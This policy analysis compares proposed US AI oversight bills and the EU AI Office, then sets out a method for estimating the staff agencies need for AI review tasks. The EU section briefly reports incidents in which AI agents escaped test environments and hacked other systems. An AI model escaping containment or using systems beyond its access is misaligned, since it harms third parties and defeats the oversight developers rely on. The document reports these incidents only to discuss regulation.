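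Licensing would give AI companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Drug companies faced slow reviews, and since 1992 they have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers. Fees can speed up decisions, though they also make the regulator partly dependent on the companies it regulates.

The July FRONTIER Act would instead let developers release models unless the government stopped them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident that caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through causes such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

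A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court. Because such cases would be rare, the regulator would need only a few experts who could check a verifier's warning within days and explain it to a judge, rather than a large licensing staff. Without them, the secretary would have to trust the verifier or do nothing.

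### Imposing penalties

To fine a company, a regulator needs a law that sets the penalty, evidence that will hold up on appeal, and lawyers. The July FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. Willful defiance would be a crime. The US attorney general would bring the cases, and state attorneys general could opt in to bring them too. This would add lawyers Commerce wouldn't have to hire.

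A fixed maximum fine takes a larger share of revenue from a smaller company. One violation fined at $1 million a day for a year would cost $365 million. That is about 7 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but around a tenth of 1 percent for Google's parent company, whose revenue is in the hundreds of billions.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. Victims could do some of the enforcement by suing. But lawsuits usually come after the harm. A victim also may not know which model caused it, so the regulator's incident reports could become important evidence.

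### What the three bills give the regulator

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares the work each bill would create. Hashim and colleagues describe the current versions. Details marked "July" come from the FRONTIER Act before Trahan revised it.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
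| Who tests the models | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Approval required before release | Binding federal standards |
| The regulator's main work | License verifiers, read reports and collect incident reports (July) | Decide on each advanced model | Set standards, test models and supervise limits on development |
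| Start-up time | Three sets of rules within 180 days (July) | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |

The bills' sponsors have published much more about the regulator's duties than about its budget. The clearest figure comes from the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, which authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now CAISSI, from fiscal 2027 to 2029, as well as pay above the normal federal scale for technical experts. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) compared this with a current appropriation of $15 million, though the Associated Press reported $10 million. At $250,000 per specialist, $100 million could pay for 400 people, or fewer if much of the money went to computing.

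The July version dropped all of this. It created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in a single line of the definitions, instead of using the existing center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill authorized no money, gave the office no hiring authority and let it charge only very limited fees. Congress could add funding separately, but the office would still start from nothing, with three sets of rules due in six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which already had staff, took longer than that to propose a single rule on training runs.

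The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise "strong government oversight" but give no budget or staff numbers. This omission is more serious than it would be for a bill that leaves testing to private firms, because the SAFE AI Act would use embedded evaluators.

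Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this wait the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. But agencies need about 18 months to plan and obtain a normal budget, so an earlier start would help only if the bill provided money and hiring authority. The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and agencies would need expert staff from the first day to use them.

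### The EU AI Office

The European Union already regulates general-purpose AI models through the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, developers' duties for these models began a year later, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Although the office existed from the start, the EU allowed two years before enforcement, six months more than the SAFE AI Act would.

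The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). This maximum rises with the company's revenue, unlike a fixed daily fine. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These experts resemble the private verifiers in the American bills, except that the regulator chooses them.

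According to the Commission, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, before the enforcement powers began. Only some of them supervise developers of large models, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption and helps EU countries apply the rest of the act. Still, the office as a whole is much larger than CAISI, which cannot impose fines.

The office's first major cases concern incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed themselves, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

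Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's jurisdiction. If they are right, the office could have enough engineers to understand the escapes and still lack the authority to punish them. The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of this problem by covering models before a company uses them internally, although an agent can also escape during testing.

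## Estimating whether an agency can do a new oversight task

A legislative aide or auditor can use the compliance record to estimate whether an agency could carry out a bill or order. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Split the directive into single tasks.
2. Find the most similar past task and the share of agencies that completed it.
3. Calculate how many staff the work needs.
4. Adjust for money, hiring time, legal authority and outside checks.
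5. State the result as a range and give the reasons.

This is a rough planning method. Nobody has tested it on later directives, and we can't use the compliance record to separate the effect of staffing from the effects of leadership or clear instructions.

### Splitting the directive

A single task has one responsible office and one result that somebody could check, such as a list of AI systems published by January 28. "Use AI responsibly" is not a task because it doesn't specify a result to check.

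The PREPARED for AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have written risk controls for agencies' own AI into law. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), gives these deadlines, among others.

| Task | Responsible | Time after enactment |
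|---|---|---|
| Name chief AI officers | Agencies | 120 days |
| Set up AI governance boards | CFO Act agencies | 120 days |
| Create a process for evaluating high-risk AI | Chief AI officers | 180 days |
| Bring high-risk AI already in use into line with the bill | Agencies | 270 days |
| Issue guidance, including templates for evaluating risk | OMB | One year |

The last two deadlines conflict. Agencies had to justify their risk ratings using OMB's template, but for AI already in use they had to finish about three months before the template was due. OMB has previously issued AI guidance years late, so the gap could have been much longer.

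### Choosing a precedent

The best precedent is a task that required the same kind of work from the same kind of agency. An agency's record of naming officials is of little use in predicting whether it can test software, and the compliance rate for large departments may overestimate the rate for small agencies. The Federation of American Scientists expects agencies with few resources to struggle most, because each agency now has to build much of its own AI governance.

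FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, is a close precedent for risk controls on individual AI systems. OMB has required agencies since 2011 to use only services that pass the review. GAO's *Cloud Security* reports that 14 of 23 agencies told OMB they were using only approved services in late 2022. The other nine, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, said they were not. That is a compliance rate of 61 percent after 11 years.

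Even 61 percent may be too high. Treasury and Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had used unapproved services, but neither was among the nine. The two agencies may have been describing a different period.

Privacy impact assessments are another useful precedent, because staff have to examine each system that handles personal data. GAO found in 2022 that 21 of 24 large agencies lacked sufficient resources for their privacy programs. Staff sometimes began an assessment too late to affect decisions about the system. Privacy offices also didn't know about every system and couldn't hold colleagues accountable for doing the assessments. More money would help with the workload but wouldn't give privacy offices authority over the people who run the systems.

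The rate also depends on the date of the count. For the 2024 compliance plans, large agencies' rate rose from 63 percent at the deadline to 86 percent four weeks later, so the lower figure is the better estimate if the deadline is firm.

### Calculating the staff

The basic formula is:

staff needed = (cases per year × hours per case) ÷ working hours per person per year

A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year. Holidays, leave and training leave perhaps 1,700 for casework.

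Suppose an agency has 90 high-impact AI systems, the number Veterans Affairs had in use in April 2026, and each takes 80 hours to review. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the agency needs 90 × 80 ÷ 1,700, or about 4.2, full-time staff to review them all in a year.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, provides a realistic cost per employee. CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) estimated that one person could write the bill's voluntary AI guidelines for $270,000 a year. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) allowed $250,000 each for three people to work on AI security flaws and incident reports. Both estimates were for NIST.

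| Assumed hours per system | Staff for 90 systems | Yearly cost | Systems one person could review in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.1 | $0.5–0.6 million | 42 |
| 80 | 4.2 | $1.1 million | 21 |
| 200 | 10.6 | $2.6–2.9 million | 8 |

Civilian agencies requested an average of $270,000 for a chief AI officer's office, which is enough to pay for one employee. That employee would have to review each system in less than 19 hours to finish all 90 in a year.

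Program offices, lawyers and technical staff would share the work. Their hours still count in the formula, but an agency may not need a new budget line for them. Most agencies also have far fewer systems to review. FedScoop reported that the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

The number of cases per year may also be smaller than the number of systems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) renews security approvals every three years or after a major change, according to its *Authorization to Operate (ATO)*. On that cycle, the agency would review 30 of its 90 systems a year, which would take 1.4 staff at 80 hours per review. If monitoring took another 20 hours a year for each of the 90 systems, the total would be 2.5 staff. But the first round would still cover all 90, and companies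 update AI models so often that major changes could require many systems to be reviewed again early.

An agency that relies on a single average can also overlook a few very demanding systems. Suppose 60 of the systems take 40 hours each, 25 take 200 and five take 560. The agency then needs six people, and the five hardest systems take more than a quarter of their time.

### How long similar reviews take

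The 40, 80 and 200 hours are assumptions, because agencies haven't published how long the controls for high-impact AI take. The best available measurements come from the Netherlands. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots in which government organizations discussed how an algorithm might affect people's fundamental rights. The standard format was five hours of meetings with three to 20 people in each, or 15 to 100 hours of staff time.

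Those hours don't include preparation, and outside moderators kept the discussions moving. Five hours was enough for many groups. Others had time to discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in general terms, and would have had to investigate further to answer the questions properly. The organizations had volunteered, so they were probably more willing than average. Several other organizations wanted to take part but didn't have enough staff that year.

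Security reviews take much longer. Yawn's *Breaking the Federal ATO Bottleneck* puts a traditional federal security assessment at about 560 hours for a team of four. This is a weak source because his company sells help with such assessments and he doesn't say how he got the figure. Based on conversations with industry experts, California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2024), estimated 750 to 1,250 hours for a cybersecurity audit, depending on the company's size.

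GAO collected agencies' estimates of the cost, not the hours, of sponsoring a cloud service through FedRAMP. Nearly all the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, and Veterans Affairs averaged about $380,000 for each of 27 services. Agencies hadn't fully tracked their actual costs, and some included work that others left out. At $250,000 a year per employee, or $147 an hour, that range equals roughly 470 to 2,700 hours.

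| Review | Hours per case | Main difference from an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rights assessment | 15–100 | Counts meetings only |
| Federal security assessment | 560 | Covers security, not accuracy or effects on people |
| California cybersecurity audit | 750–1,250 | Covers a whole company |
| Sponsoring a cloud service | 470–2,700 | Converted from inconsistent cost estimates |

Forty hours therefore seems plausible for reviewing a simple tool or checking documents that someone else has prepared, but it is probably too low for a first review that includes new tests. Even 80 hours may be low as an average. If reviewing each AI system took as long as Yawn's security assessment, 90 reviews would need about 30 people.

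### Adjusting the estimate

Salaries may be a small part of what a new oversight task costs. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), CBO expected the bill to require five full-time employees and cost $35 million over 2026–2031, or $7 million in a typical year. Five people at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year. The bill also requires agencies to run online platforms for collecting and sharing information about threats. A formula based only on staffing would have given the same estimate for a bill to create a Chief AI Officers Council, which also needed five employees. CBO (2023) estimated that the council would cost $10 million over 2023–2028, including travel and technology.

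These estimates also assume that Congress will provide the money. A bill can authorize spending without appropriating any, and an authorization alone doesn't give an agency money to hire people. Until the appropriation passes, an aide should count only the staff the agency already has.

Hiring time increases the number of people needed, because the deadline usually doesn't move. Under the PREPARED for AI Act's 270-day limit, 90 reviews of 80 hours each would have needed 5.7 people, compared with 4.2 over a full year. If hiring took the first 90 days, the agency would have needed 8.6 people for the remaining 180.

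Extra staff or money can't make up for missing legal authority. If an agency can't legally demand the records it needs for a task or stop a system that fails, the estimate for that task should be "not feasible."

An agency's reported completion rate is best treated as an upper limit if nobody outside the agency has checked its work. Homeland Security, for example, had an AI strategy but no plan for implementing it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department's inspector general also found that the department couldn't adequately monitor whether its AI met privacy and civil rights requirements, and attributed this to a lack of resources. A public search would have found the strategy but not these problems.

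### Stating the result

The agency with 90 systems would probably need four to 11 full-time reviewers for a year to complete the first round, at a cost of $1 million to $3 million plus any testing equipment. With one funded position and no help from other offices, it would finish eight to 21 systems in that year. The range leaves out the 40-hour case because, judging by the comparable reviews, it is probably too optimistic.

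The biggest uncertainty is the number of hours per system, which the agency could reduce with little effort by timing its first ten reviews. Ten reviews should show whether the average is closer to 40 hours or 200, though they wouldn't give a precise figure. The agency should choose the systems for these reviews at random, since staff will be tempted to start with the easy ones.

### Six oversight tasks

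The ratings below are judgments about what agencies could do with the staff, money and legal powers they had in early December 2026. "Large agencies" are the 35 in the 2024 Stanford count.

| Task | Closest precedent | Main bottleneck | Feasible now? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document from a named office | 2024 compliance plans or statements: 30 of 35 large agencies within four weeks of the deadline | Leaders' attention | Yes, though it may be late | High |
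| Appointing an official | Chief AI officers: 33 of 35 large agencies by October 2024 | The official's time | Yes | High |
| An annual inventory | Fiscal 2022 AI inventories: 20 large agencies had one, but only five gave full details of every use | Finding systems that offices don't report | Yes, but probably incomplete | High |
| Risk controls on each system | April 2026 controls: Veterans Affairs documented 90 systems; five departments posted no update | Reviewers' hours | At agencies with few systems or many experts | Medium |
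| Frontier model tests | The Commerce Department's testing agreements with five developers | Specialists and computing | For some models and some risks | Medium |
| Continuous supervision of companies | Commerce's proposed quarterly reports, which never began | Legal authority, then expert staff | No | High |

CBO's cost estimates are consistent with the top half of the table. CBO's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) estimated that the bill, which centers on a risk assessment, would cost less than $500,000 over five years. For another bill, CBO (2024) estimated that requiring agencies to write governance charters for AI and report on it would cost $6 million over 2024–2029.

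Cost estimates for the harder tasks are less reliable. The PREPARED for AI Act would have required agencies to assess the safety of their AI systems. CBO expected the bill's policy and reporting requirements to cost $5 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the next four, but gave no separate amount for assessing individual systems. One million dollars pays for about four employees across the whole government, enough to assess roughly 90 systems at 80 hours each. CBO may have left out the assessments because OMB's 2024 memorandum already required agencies to do similar work. A lawmaker who read only the total could still easily have concluded that the controls would cost little.

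There may be no estimate of what it would cost an agency to supervise companies. A Senate bill, S. 3312, would have required some AI developers to report to the Commerce Department and meet its testing standards. It would also have required agencies to plan how they would oversee the systems. CBO (2024) did not estimate what these requirements would cost the agencies.

### What AI tools could save

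AI could reduce the hours per case, especially the time staff spend searching old documents and drafting new ones. CMS tried this with RapidATO, a project to speed up security approvals. *AI in Action: The Story of RapidATO*, an undated account, says an adviser first did the work by hand. He searched more than 100,000 pages for text that a new project could reuse, and took material from about 250 security plans. The new project got its approval in one month instead of more than three.

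CMS then built machine learning tools to find reusable passages automatically, but security experts still had to check and finalize the passages. The account includes no figure for the time the AI saved, so the only measured improvement came from reusing documents before the AI was available.

Agencies can save review time without AI by reusing existing work. CPPA assumed that companies already using a recognized security framework would spend 30 percent less on an audit, and also tested 10 and 50 percent because it had no firm data. A 30 percent saving would cut an 80-hour AI review to 56 hours and the staff needed for 90 systems from 4.2 to about three. Agencies can reuse OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which analyzes common uses of AI in hiring and discusses whether they are high-impact, though each agency still has to make its own determination.

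Today's AI agents can do more than RapidATO's text matching, including drafting an impact assessment and writing and running test cases. Suppose an 80-hour review consists of 50 hours of searching and drafting and 30 hours of testing and judgment. If an agent cut the 50 hours to 10 but checking its work added 15, the review would take 55 hours, and 90 systems would need 2.9 staff. If checking took 40 hours, the agency would save no time.

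Sampling can shorten some of the checking. If an AI tool drafted 90 assessments with 20 factual statements in each, an employee could check 60 of the 1,800 statements at random. If all 60 were correct, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 5 percent. The check would take 15 hours at 15 minutes per statement.

A sample could still miss a few serious errors, so someone should check every statement that the agency relies on to keep a risky system running. Sampling also would not reveal a danger missing from the AI's output. Finding such a danger takes a person who knows how the agency uses the system.

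The Dutch pilots suggest another drawback of using an AI agent for the assessment. The agent could fill in the form in minutes, but the agency would lose the discussion, which was the most useful part. Participants valued hearing how lawyers, engineers and other colleagues saw the same algorithm, and Straatman and colleagues warn against treating the assessment as a box to tick.

AI tools may help more with inventories. They could search an agency's contracts and privacy assessments for systems missing from its list, and an employee could dismiss a false match in minutes. This would address the main bottleneck without letting the AI decide whether a system is safe.

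### If Congress funded the work

A bill's sponsor could fairly object that these precedents are too pessimistic a guide, because agencies had no new money for most of the tasks. The year 2000 conversion went much better, with billions of dollars and close supervision. On a smaller scale, GSA's software unit, 18F, formed a team that cut the time for security approvals to 30 days, down from six to 18 months, according to Federal News Network.

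18F (2018) recommended smaller systems, consistent tools and a team that concentrates on one approval at a time, because people lose time when they switch between tasks. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a real reduction in work. But the published figures measure waiting time, not hours of work. An 80-hour review can take six months if it sits in a queue, while one person working on nothing else could finish it in two weeks. A funded team may therefore be able to meet a deadline much shorter than the old average, provided it has enough people for the total hours.

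An estimator can handle the objection by making two estimates, one with present resources and one with the proposed funding. The funded estimate should use funded precedents and start when the money and staff would arrive. It also needs a plan for later years, because an agency can close a team, as GSA did with 18F in 2025, while approvals that expire every three years still need renewing.

Funding would probably improve the rating for risk controls most. One to three million dollars is a small sum for a department large enough to have 90 high-impact systems, and the work mostly requires staff time. The rating for frontier testing would also improve, but more slowly, because the government would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. Supervising companies would remain infeasible until Congress gave an agency the power to demand their records and act on what it found.
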